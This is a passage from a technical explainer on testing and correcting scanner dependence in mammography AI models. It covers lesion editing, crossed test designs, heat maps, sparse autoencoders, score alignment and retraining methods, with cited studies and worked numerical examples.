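*I* = *I*₀ × (1 − *λM*)

where *M* is 1 on the calcification and 0 elsewhere, and *λ* sets the contrast. With a contrast of 8%, a raw pixel value of 1,000 becomes 920, because calcium lets fewer X-rays through to the detector.

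The method of inserting a lesion has to suit the scanner, because how brightly calcifications stand out in a processed image depends on the manufacturer's software. If the auditor can run that software, the best method is to insert the lesion into the raw image and process the result. Otherwise, the auditor needs to correct the inserted lesion's contrast. Van Camp and colleagues measured how processing changed the contrast of real calcifications on two GE and two Siemens scanner models, and used a separate correction for each. Without this step, the same lesion could look fainter on one scanner than on another because of how it was inserted.

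A more demanding test is to insert the same lesion at several contrast levels, since the score should rise with contrast. *Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography* prepared such images from 120 raw mammograms without suspicious findings to find the faintest cluster each radiologist could detect. Running a detection model on such a series from two scanners would show whether the model needs the lesion to be more visible on one scanner than on the other.

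Diffusion models can add lesions as well as erase them. *MAM-E* (2023) describes a program that can paint a lesion anywhere in a healthy mammogram, but the researchers call their test of how a classifier responds preliminary. Because the program learns what lesions look like from examples, its user has less control over the lesion's margin than with a geometric model.

These tools make a test of morphology possible, but none of the studies measured how much a detection model's score changes when only the lesion's form changes. An auditor would have to measure this for the model in question, after radiologists who don't know each lesion's intended type have confirmed that the benign and suspicious lesions look as intended.

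### Crossing lesion, form and scanner

Testing the lesion and the scanner separately can miss cases where the scanner changes how the model responds to lesions. A crossed design avoids this by scoring every combination of the two for the same women. The auditor starts with mammograms that contain a lesion and makes a second version of each with the lesion erased. The auditor then adds a copy of each version converted to look like another scanner's image, which gives four images per woman.

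These are invented averages for such a test, in log-odds:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Lesion erased | −3.0 | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| **Lesion effect** | **4.2** | **4.2** | |

The lesion raises the score by the same amount on both scanners: 1.2 − (−3.0) = 4.2 on scanner A and 2.0 − (−2.2) = 4.2 on scanner B. Scores are 0.8 higher on scanner B than on scanner A, with or without the lesion.

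With a lesion effect more than five times the scanner effect, a developer might call the scanner effect unimportant. But a lesion effect compares women with and without a visible lesion, while recalls depend on how many women are close to the threshold. Suppose that the log-odds of healthy women on scanner A are normally distributed around −3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that those of women with cancer have the same spread around 1.2. A threshold of −0.18 would flag 3.0% of the healthy women. On scanner B, both distributions move up by 0.8:

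| At a threshold of −0.18 | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women flagged | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Women with cancer flagged | 82% | 93% |

For every 1,000 healthy women, scanner B would produce 59 more false alarms. If 8 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, it would also flag about one more cancer per 1,000 women screened. False alarms nearly triple because the threshold lies in the upper tail of the healthy women's scores, where many women are just below it. Something similar happened in Scotland, where an upgrade raised Mia's scores near the threshold by roughly 0.7 and about tripled its recall rate.

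The model would meet the sample dependence claim's requirement that the score fall by at least 1.0 when only the lesion is removed, but it would exceed the claim's limit of 0.1 on the scanner effect. Even a shift of 0.1 would raise the share of healthy women flagged from 3.0% to about 3.5% in this example, outside the claim's range of 2.7% to 3.3% for the recall rate. An auditor should therefore check the recall rate as well as the average effect.

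Adding a benign form of the lesion at the same place can help explain a scanner effect. Suppose the auditor replaces each cancer with a smooth mass of the same size and density, and gets these averages:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious form | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Benign form | −1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| No lesion | −3.0 | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| **Form effect** | **2.6** | **1.6** | |

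The lesion effect for the suspicious form is 4.2 on both scanners, so the simpler test would have missed the difference. The form effect, which is the suspicious score minus the benign one, is 1.0 smaller on scanner B. The model distinguishes the two forms less well there, perhaps because scanner B's sharpening makes smooth margins look irregular. That would be sensitivity to an acquisition shift. The 0.8 shift in breasts without a lesion needs another explanation. It could come from a shortcut, but the model may also be mistaking scanner B's noise for calcifications, so the auditor should check what the model marks in those images.

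When the auditor combines the edits, every image should go through the same number of them. Versions that keep the lesion should have a sham edit in healthy tissue, and versions that keep the original scanner should pass through the conversion program without a change of scanner. The auditor should also start with images of some women from each scanner and convert them in both directions, as when testing the scanner alone.

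The number of women needed depends on how much the change in score between scanners varies from woman to woman. If the standard deviation of that change is 1.0, estimating the average to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 385 women. If it is 0.5, about 100 are enough. The four or six images of one woman are not independent, so the auditor should calculate an average difference for each woman, then average across women. Confirming that the average change is within ±0.1 takes more women than estimating it to that precision, because the whole confidence interval has to fall within the limit.

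## What heat maps and internal features can show

Editing mammograms and having radiologists check the edits takes time, whereas a program can draw a heat map in seconds. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the model's score. Jaheen notes that when a map highlights the lesion, people take it as evidence that the score is based on the cancer.

### How programs compute heat maps

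Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. The program blurs one small window of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Jaheen moved a 12.5 mm window across the breast in 6 mm steps.

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, starts from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of many coarse grids, each recording where one learned feature appears in the image. For each grid *A*<sub>*k*</sub>, the program calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if the feature became slightly stronger. It averages the gradient over all positions to get a weight *α*<sub>*k*</sub>, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

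map = max(0, Σ *α*<sub>*k*</sub>*A*<sub>*k*</sub>)

In Jaheen's study, each cell of the resulting map covered about 6 mm.

Integrated Gradients calculates how much each pixel contributes to the model's score. It brightens a black image in small steps until the image becomes the mammogram, and averages each pixel's gradient over the steps. A pixel's contribution is its brightness multiplied by this average. The contributions add up to the difference in score between the mammogram and the black image.

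### Why a map on the lesion can miss the scanner

The invented model from the crossed test scores breasts without a lesion at −3.0 on scanner A and −2.2 on scanner B, and its recall threshold is −0.18. If a faint finding adds 2.4 on either scanner, a woman with that finding scores −0.6 on scanner A and is not recalled, but scores 0.2 on scanner B and is recalled.

An occlusion map would show one bright spot on the finding in both cases, even though the scanner determined whether the woman was recalled. Blurring the finding lowers the score by 2.4 on either scanner. Blurring any other window removes little of the scanner's effect, because the same noise and contrast fill the rest of the image. If the extra 0.8 came evenly from 400 windows, blurring each one would lower the score by 0.002, and the finding would appear 1,200 times as strong as any other window.

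Integrated Gradients does include the 0.8 in its total, but spreads it over so many pixels that nobody would see it. Rescaling the map can remove it completely. For example, Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* (2023). If a program does this by subtracting the map's lowest value, an even background disappears. An auditor could keep the original values and compare their totals between scanners, but each total is just the score minus a constant, so comparing the scores is simpler.

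At best, a heat map centred on the lesion shows that the pixels there influence the score for that image, but not whether the model responds to the lesion's shape, its brightness or how sharply the scanner rendered its edges.

### How well maps find lesions

Heat maps often miss the lesion. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods. Five of them judged the explanations only by eye, and none tested whether explanations helped radiologists. In one of the studies, the map's brightest point fell inside the radiologist's box around the lesion 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% of the time for two variants. These rates were almost the same when the classifier had correctly identified the cancer.

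Jaheen counted a hit when the heat map's brightest point was within 5 mm of the lesion. Across 1,345 images with a malignant lesion, Grad-CAM hit 58% of lesions in less dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. Much of this gap arose because calcifications were more common in dense breasts and Grad-CAM hit them less often. After adjustment for lesion type, size and other factors, the gap was 7.6 percentage points, which was not significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

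A heat map can miss a lesion because the map is inaccurate or because the classifier did not use the lesion. To distinguish between these causes, Jaheen removed between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels, starting with either those the map ranked highest or those it ranked lowest. In 94% to 99% of images, the score fell more when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. The maps therefore contained information about what the classifiers used, and some of the misses probably occurred because the classifiers were using something other than the lesion. However, the test is fairly weak, because a map only slightly better than a random one can pass it.

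Another check replaces all the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the maps still behave the same way, they reflect the image rather than anything the network learned. Jaheen used this check to examine the gap in lesion saliency between dense and less dense breasts. He measured the ratio of saliency per pixel in the lesion to that in the rest of the breast, on a scale where each step of 1 doubles the ratio. Grad-CAM's gap was 0.84 larger with trained networks than with randomised ones, which showed no gap, so the gap depended on what the networks had learned. This check does not show that the trained networks had learned the right things.

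Pertuz and colleagues tested four openly published detection models on 191 Finnish women with cancer and 191 without. They compared each model's Grad-CAM maps with lesion outlines drawn by two radiologists, calculating overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The models' median overlaps ranged from 4.2% to 38.0%, even though the team chose each map's cut-off to maximize the overlap. The most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.69, had the lowest overlap.

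The team concludes that successful models draw on large parts of the image, not just the lesion. That may be true of this one model, but the other three had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.57, so their maps explain scores barely better than guessing. A coarse map can also miss a small lesion that the model is using.

The study's design is more informative about scanners than the heat maps are. The study matched each woman with cancer to a woman without cancer who was of similar age and was examined on the same type of machine, so no model could improve its AUC by favouring Philips or GE images. The best model's AUC of 0.69 must therefore have come from something else. That model could still have given higher scores to images from one make than from the other.

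### Whether maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

An auditor who already suspects a scanner shortcut can test for it directly, so a heat map would be more useful if it could reveal a shortcut no one had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same label. To confirm that their "spurious" models relied on the shortcut, they added it to other images. This changed the prediction more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the "normal" models.

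They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the models estimated the age of the bones:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
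| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model's map of an untagged image, against the normal model's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against heat maps. The maps highlighted the tag considerably even when the model did not use it, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence of a shortcut.

The third row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to reveal the problem. Their results support this less clearly, because for three of the four methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar, so the maps did differ. But a hospital normally has only one version of a model and no sound copy to compare it with.

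All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Of the three shortcuts, this one is the most similar to a scanner's trace, which is even harder to locate because it covers the lesion as well as the background.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For spurious models, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The only group to reject these models, with a median of 2, had received the warning and seen the results of a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. That method also failed to detect the blur.

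*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply from the same year (2022), is more optimistic. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may reveal a shortcut the user does not suspect. To make that comparison, an auditor of a mammography product would still need a version trained without the shortcut.

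### A model that gives the margin as its reason

Researchers can also build the reasons into the calculation. *IAIA-BL* describes a model from Duke University that judges whether a mass is malignant from its margin, once a radiologist has marked the mass. It works in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the mass and some tissue around it into a 14 by 14 grid of features.
2. The model compares every cell of the grid with 11 prototypes, which are features of small patches from training images. Four come from circumscribed (sharply defined) margins, three from indistinct ones and four from spiculated ones. If *d* is the squared distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + *ε*)), where *ε* is a small constant.
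3. For each prototype, the model averages the nine most similar cells. It combines these averages into one score for each type of margin.
4. It calculates malignancy as −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated, then subtracts 155 and divides by 100 to get the log-odds.

An increase of 10 in the spiculated score therefore raises the log-odds by 0.6, and the same increase in the circumscribed score lowers them by 1.6.

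An earlier version without special training was accurate but responded to irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of the lesion margin in 30 images. Training penalized the model if a prototype of the correct type responded outside these marks, or if a prototype of another type responded anywhere. In images without such detailed marks, the penalty applied to responses outside the lesion.

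The researchers compared the model with an ordinary network, using Grad-CAM to find where the ordinary network responded most strongly:

| | IAIA-BL | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| AUC for malignancy | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Share of strongest responses inside the lesion | 94% | 45% |
| Share on the marked parts of the margin | 41% | 21% |

Radiologists estimating malignancy on the same images reached an AUC of 0.91. The test set had only 78 images, so the differences in AUC could be due to chance. The test images were also easier than those in clinical practice, because the team excluded masses with obscured margins, which made up about half of the 1,136 images.

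The stated reasons do determine the malignancy score, since the last step uses only the three margin scores. The researchers also trained that step separately, so the malignancy labels could not influence how the model scored margins. But the "spiculated" score may not measure only spiculation. Similarity to a prototype is a distance between learned features, and those features may include sharpness and noise. Each grid cell also draws on pixels well beyond its own position. If a software upgrade sharpened every edge, an indistinct margin might start to resemble the circumscribed prototypes, and the malignancy score would fall because of the software, even though the stated reason would be the margin.

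Pesapane and colleagues describe a study in which an interpretable model kept responding to the relevant parts of lesions in images from other hospitals, although its AUC fell on some tasks. Responding to the right region evidently doesn't guarantee the same results on unfamiliar images.

### Switching internal features on and off

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to separate them. It converts the model's internal numbers into a much longer list, mostly zeros for any given patch of the image, and then reconstructs the original numbers from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activity in the list. Ideally, each entry then stands for one recognisable thing, such as a mass or the nipple.

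*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their radiology reports. The autoencoder turned the 2,048 numbers at each position into 16,384 features. Classifiers that used the reconstructed numbers lost less than 2% of their AUC. After fine-tuning, they reached an AUC of 0.979 for suspicious calcifications and 0.855 for masses.

Nakka then ranked the features by their average activity in images with and without the finding. Keeping only the ten most active in each group, and setting all the others to zero, nearly restored the original AUC in several cases. In the reverse test, setting more than the top ten to zero sharply lowered the AUC.

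This shows that the classifiers depended on a small set of features, but not that those features represent lesions. Ranking by activity also selects features that respond strongly to ordinary tissue. Removing the most active features might also damage any classifier because it changes so much. A better control would remove equally active features unrelated to the finding.

A few of these features are most active in places that partly overlap with lesions, which gives some reassurance. Nakka drew boxes around the places where each feature was most active and compared them with radiologists' boxes, using a precision score from 0 to 1. The top four mass features scored 0.29 to 0.32, but three others in the top ten scored zero. The calcification features scored 0.005 to 0.278. Based on example images, Nakka judges the calcification features to be better aligned with lesions than the mass features,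 but their average precision was lower (0.11 compared with 0.17).

Another feature responded to the background and was active whether or not calcifications were present. Nakka takes this as a sign that the model relies partly on irrelevant information. Switching the feature off might hardly change the AUC but could still shift every score, as a scanner effect does, so an auditor should measure the change in both the AUC and the scores.

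In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used a similar autoencoder on a model trained on 821,326 mammograms and measured each feature's effect on predicted cancer risk. For each feature, they calculated a Shapley value, which is the average change in predicted risk when that feature is added to others, using 100 random orders. They also set single features to zero and checked which sentence of the radiology report then matched the image less well. In one high-risk case, the most influential feature was active at a mass in the left breast, and setting it to zero most weakened the match with the sentence reporting that mass.

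This is closer to a test of dependence because it measures the model's output. But the evidence consists of individual examples, so it does not show how often the influential features correspond to lesions. The risk predictor had also learned to imitate the scores of Mirai, the five-year risk model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have inherited Mirai's biases. These could include any dependence on the scanner.

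Recent work has extended the method to other medical images. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a general medical model's performance. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to screen features for shortcuts, tested on a pneumothorax classifier whose positive training images all showed a chest drain. For each feature, an AI agent looked at X-rays with the most active patches marked and decided whether the marked structure was a shortcut. This screening suits shortcuts that anyone can recognise, such as a drain or printed text. Scanner noise has no outline, so the agent would probably see only ordinary tissue.

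To find a scanner shortcut, an auditor could instead look for features that change when only the scanner changes, using converted images or images from before and after an upgrade. If switching off one such feature lowered the average score of healthy breasts on scanner B from −2.2 to −2.9 and left scanner A at −3.0, the feature would account for 0.7 of the 0.8 difference. The auditor should then check that lesions still change the score by the same amount, because the feature might also respond to the sharpness of a spiculated margin. Neither of the two mammography studies tried this.

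### Finding the layer where a shortcut appears

The early layers of a network respond to simple patterns such as edges and texture, and later layers combine these into larger structures. A shortcut based on noise might therefore appear earlier than real evidence of a mass. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, looked for such differences using prediction depth, the earliest layer from which simple classifiers attached to that layer and every later one agree with the network's final answer. By combining this with a measure of how much two distributions differ, they identified the layers where several planted shortcuts appeared. The depth at which a shortcut appeared was related to its visual complexity and to how much the model relied on it.

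*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a later experiment on chest X-rays in which one shortcut was faint noise, much like the trace a scanner leaves. A network trained with this noise as a clue became overconfident in its earliest layers. When the shortcut was confined to one part of the image, the overconfidence appeared mostly in later layers.

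*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found instead that the shortcut was spread across the whole network. The researchers compared training on clean and skewed data to measure how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean images. Early layers mostly picked up the false clue, while deep layers mostly lost the real features. The two findings are compatible if a clue first becomes visible in the early layers but much of the loss of accuracy arises in later ones. Altering only the layer where the clue first appears may therefore not remove the shortcut.

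Confidence in a model's early layers is also ambiguous in mammography, because those layers could detect a calcification, which is a small, simple pattern. An auditor would need to see this confidence in images of breasts without calcifications before suspecting the scanner.

### Which results count as evidence

A result is evidence that the model depends on something if someone changed only that thing and measured how the model's score changed. Other results are still useful for choosing what to change.

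| Result | What it supports | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients highlights the lesion | The lesion may influence this score | Erase the lesion, then change only its form |
| Blurring the lesion lowers the score | The score depends on something at that place, unless the blur itself caused the fall | Blur a similar healthy region |
| A map highlights tissue away from the lesion | The model may use that tissue | Look for a second lesion, then edit the tissue |
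| The margin scores in a prototype model are high for spiculation | The malignancy score follows from them | Change only the margin, then only the scanner |
| Switching off an internal feature changes the score | The score depends on that feature | Find out whether the lesion or the scanner activates it |
| Early layers are already confident | A simple property of the image may predict the label | Compare cancer prevalence by scanner, then convert images |

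Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and all analysis of internal features and layers require the network itself, which companies rarely share. An outside auditor who can only submit altered images and read the scores can still make an occlusion map. The same access is enough to run the tests in which lesions are erased or images are converted to look as if they came from another scanner.

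## Correcting scanner dependence and rechecking after upgrades

A screening programme that finds a scanner effect can adjust the model's scores or ask the developer to retrain the model. Adjusting the scores, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each software version, does not change the model. Retraining can change which features the model uses, but it can also make the model worse at detecting lesions.

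In the invented crossed test, subtracting 0.8 in log-odds from every scanner B score would correct the scores of breasts with a suspicious mass or no lesion, but smooth masses would still score 1.0 too high. Stretching the scale could lower their average, but any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order would leave the model no better at telling smooth masses from spiculated ones on scanner B.

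The check afterwards therefore depends on the type of repair:

| Repair | What it changes | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The cut-off for recall | Recall rate and sensitivity, on examinations that nobody used to set the threshold |
| Prediction alignment | The scale of the scores | Sensitivity, AUC and the share of women with cancer on the new scanner |
| Standardised image brightness | The model's input | Scanner, lesion and form effects |
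| Balanced data, invariant learning or disentangled features | The features the model learns | Scanner, lesion and form effects, and AUC within each scanner |

### Aligning the scores of a new scanner

A clinic with a new scanner has scores within days but has to wait much longer for outcomes. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, describe a way to adjust scores without knowing who has cancer. The researchers came from Imperial College London, Kheiron and several hospitals. Their method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, has three steps:

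1. Collect scores from a reference scanner, for which the threshold is already right, and from the new scanner. For each scanner, calculate the share of images that score at or below each value.
2. Match each score on the new scanner to the reference score with the same share at or below it, and draw straight lines between the matched points.
3. Use this mapping to convert every later score from the new scanner.

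If *F*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) and *F*<sub>ref</sub>(*s*) are the shares of images that score *s* or lower on the new and reference scanners, a score *s* on the new scanner becomes *F*<sub>ref</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*F*<sub>new</sub>(*s*)). For example, if 95% of images score 0.60 or lower on the new scanner and 0.40 or lower on the reference scanner, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.40.

The team trained a network on British mammograms and chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on Hologic images. They then tested it on three other makes. The Youden index in this table is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1:

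| New scanner | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, Britain | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, Britain | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The AUC was about 0.89 on every scanner make, so the network ranked images well even where its threshold was badly wrong. Alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three makes, but it raised their sum only for Giotto. For Siemens and GE, the gain in one roughly equaled the loss in the other.

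All the Giotto images came from Hungary and all the others from Britain. In the peer review file of *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, a reviewer asked how the team could attribute the shift to the scanner alone. The team acknowledged that the populations may differ but said alignment had restored the balance anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but that possible difference means the largest gain is not a measurement of a scanner effect.

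Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images. They recalculated the mapping every week from the previous two weeks of scores, and the balance soon recovered. But in the first week after an update, the mapping is still based entirely on scores from the old software, so the correction cannot start until the second week.

They found that 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough for good results. That sample size suits a threshold that flags a large share of images. If a programme recalls 3% of women, only 7 or 8 of 250 examinations lie above the threshold, so it could easily go on to flag anywhere from 1% to 5%. A programme with a low recall rate needs several thousand examinations to align its scores accurately.

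### When the new site has more cancer

Alignment assumes that cancer is about equally common at both sites. Suppose a programme sets its threshold at a screening site where 0.8% of women have cancer, then starts using the model at a diagnostic clinic where 8% do. The scanners are identical, so the scores need no correction. With the same invented score distributions as in the crossed test, the results for 10,000 women at each site would be:

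| | Screening site | Diagnostic clinic, original scores | Diagnostic clinic, aligned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 80 | 800 | 800 |
| Women flagged | 364 | 933 | 364 |
| Cancers flagged | 66 | 657 | 350 |
| Healthy women flagged | 298 | 276 | 14 |

The clinic should flag a larger share of women than the screening site because a larger share of them have cancer. Alignment removes this difference as if the scanner had caused it, lowering the clinic's scores until both sites flag the same share. Sensitivity falls from 82% to 44%, and the clinic misses 307 more cancers.

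A smaller difference in cancer prevalence would lower sensitivity much less. If 1.6% of women at the new site had cancer, sensitivity would fall only from 82% to 79%, because most women with scores near the threshold would still be healthy.

The recall rate can't reveal this mistake, because alignment returns it to its old value whether or not the correction was right. For the same reason, it can't reveal that a failing detector is making cancers harder to see. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days to investigate. If the new site's share of cancers is known, they recommend resampling the reference set to match that share before aligning.

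### Identifying the type of shift

In 2025 the Imperial group published a method that tries to automate part of this investigation. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, distinguish a prevalence shift, in which a condition becomes more or less common, from a covariate shift, in which the images themselves change. The method works as follows:

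1. Compare the new images with a reference set in two ways, by the model's outputs and by features from a separate network that learned from everyday photographs without labels. If neither comparison shows a significant difference, stop.
2. Estimate from the model's outputs how common the condition is in the new images, and resample the reference set to match.
3. Compare the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is a prevalence shift. If it remains, the images have changed.
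4. If the images have changed, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, both kinds of shift are present. Otherwise, only the images have changed.

The two comparisons in the first step complement each other. In the team's tests, comparing outputs worked better for detecting changes in prevalence, while comparing features worked better for detecting changes of scanner.

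With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammography, the method correctly identified an average of 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts across mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. When both the prevalence and the share of female patients changed in the chest X-rays, the average was 75%.

The mammography task was to assess breast density. In one test, the share of women in each of the two extreme density categories rose from 7% to 15%, or about 20 more women in each category among 250. Cancer is far rarer, so even if its prevalence doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, 250 examinations would contain about 4 cancers instead of 2, too few for a reliable estimate. A move to a diagnostic clinic would raise the number to about 20, which the method might detect. The method could therefore help prevent the most harmful alignment errors, although nobody has tested it on cancer detection.

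The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a change in which women are screened, because both alter the images. An auditor still needs the image headers and the women's ages, breast densities and screening histories to tell the two apart.

### Training a model to ignore the site

Retraining tries to remove the dependence itself. Invariant learning does this by favouring features that work equally well at every site. One version, variance risk extrapolation (VREx), minimises

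total error over all sites + *λ* × variance of the error between sites,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one model has errors of 0.20 and 0.40 at two sites and another has an error of 0.33 at both. Ordinary training prefers the first model, with a total of 0.60 against 0.66. With *λ* = 10, the first model's total becomes 0.70 and VREx prefers the second. The preferred model is better at the difficult site, but considerably worse at the easy one.

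Another version, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), penalises features if any site would benefit from weighting them differently. Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, tested both versions. They trained two types of network on five public datasets from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus, then measured the AUC on Egyptian and Swedish datasets that they had kept out of training:

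| Training method | ConvNeXt, Egypt | ConvNeXt, Sweden | ResNet34, Egypt | ResNet34, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully optimised | 0.832 | 0.727 | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| Ordinary, as IRM with no penalty | 0.798 | 0.669 | 0.652 | 0.549 |
| VREx | 0.785 | 0.596 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| IRM | 0.709 | 0.580 | 0.436 | 0.495 |

Ordinary training did best in every column. Vo and colleagues conclude that developers currently gain more from varied training data than from these penalties.

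Some of that advantage probably came from better optimisation, since ordinary training did worse when it was run as IRM with the penalty set to zero. Compared with that zero-penalty version, VREx was better for ResNet34 and worse for ConvNeXt. IRM did worst in all four columns, so the evidence against it is stronger. Vo and colleagues did not report repeated runs, and their sites differed in patients, labels and whether images were film or digital, so the experiment is weak evidence about scanners in particular. It does show that a penalty meant to remove site differences can leave a model less useful at a new site.

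### Standardising the images

An earlier study had more success by changing the images. In *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) trained mass detectors using only Hologic images from OPTIMAM. They compared eight types of detector and tried to improve the one that performed best on unfamiliar datasets.

The most effective single change was to standardise brightness. The program learns a typical brightness distribution from the training images, then adjusts each new image so that similar tissue has similar pixel values. Prediction alignment uses much the same mathematics, but on scores instead of pixels. The best combination also blacked out tiny patches of the training images and used a different network to extract features. These are the shares of masses detected at an average of 0.75 false marks per image:

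| Test images | Original detector | Standardised brightness | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 94.8% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| Siemens | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| GE | 77.1% | 93.4% | 97.6% |
| Philips | 80.4% | 89.6% | 92.9% |
| INbreast (Siemens) | 85.8% | 96.9% | 100% |
| BCDR (Siemens) | 73.2% | 72.9% | 76.5% |

The gains on GE and Philips images are large, and the confidence intervals before and after standardisation do not overlap. The detector was trained on images from a single make of scanner, so it could not have learned to use the make as a clue to the label. Standardisation therefore reduced its sensitivity to an acquisition shift rather than removing a shortcut based on make.

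Standardising brightness did not improve detection on BCDR, a Portuguese collection. The remaining problem was probably in the lesions rather than the scanner, because 55% of BCDR's masses were benign and 15% were smaller than 5 mm, compared with 9% and under 1% in the training set. Training the detector further on some BCDR images raised the area under its detection curve from 0.69 to 0.78 for the best combination. Further training on Philips images lowered the area slightly, from 0.83 to 0.82. Garrucho and colleagues attribute such losses to forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on a small new dataset.

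Some attempts to make the detector more robust made it worse. Adding random textures to the training images lowered the average area under the curve from 0.79 to 0.77. Spreading pixel values more evenly across the brightness range harmed performance so much that the team left out the results. All the test images came from women with masses, so this study can't be used to estimate how many false alarms these changes would cause in ordinary screening.

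### Separating scanner features from disease features

Feature disentanglement divides a network's internal features into two groups, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting a known nuisance such as the scanner. Training then penalises any statistical dependence between the groups. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on handwritten digits, chest X-rays in which the patient's sex was the shortcut, and retinal scans with an added faint filter that imitated acquisition noise. The comparison did not include mammograms.

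In training, the clue matched the label in 95% of images. In the hardest test, the researchers reversed this relationship, so a model that relied on the clue would do badly:

| Training method | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balanced data only | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Penalty on distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Balanced data and penalty on distance correlation | 0.85 | 0.98 |
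| Penalty on mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Penalty on maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 |

Distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy were each used as a penalty to keep the two groups of features apart. On the chest X-rays, balancing the data did about as well as any of the penalties. On the retinal scans, where the clue was most like a scanner's trace, combining balanced data with a penalty did better. On the standard chest X-ray test, the maximum mean discrepancy penalty did worse than ordinary training, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.79.

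The correlation in this experiment was also far stronger than the ones auditors have found in mammography. A clue that matches a balanced label 95% of the time has an odds ratio of 361. In the American and British training data that Tsue and colleagues studied, the odds ratios between scanner and cancer were 2.5 and 3.5. Müller and Berens found that the repairs generally helped less when the correlation was weaker, so a mammography developer should expect smaller gains. They also warn that a model can switch to another shortcut once training has removed the first.

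### Removing the lesion along with the scanner

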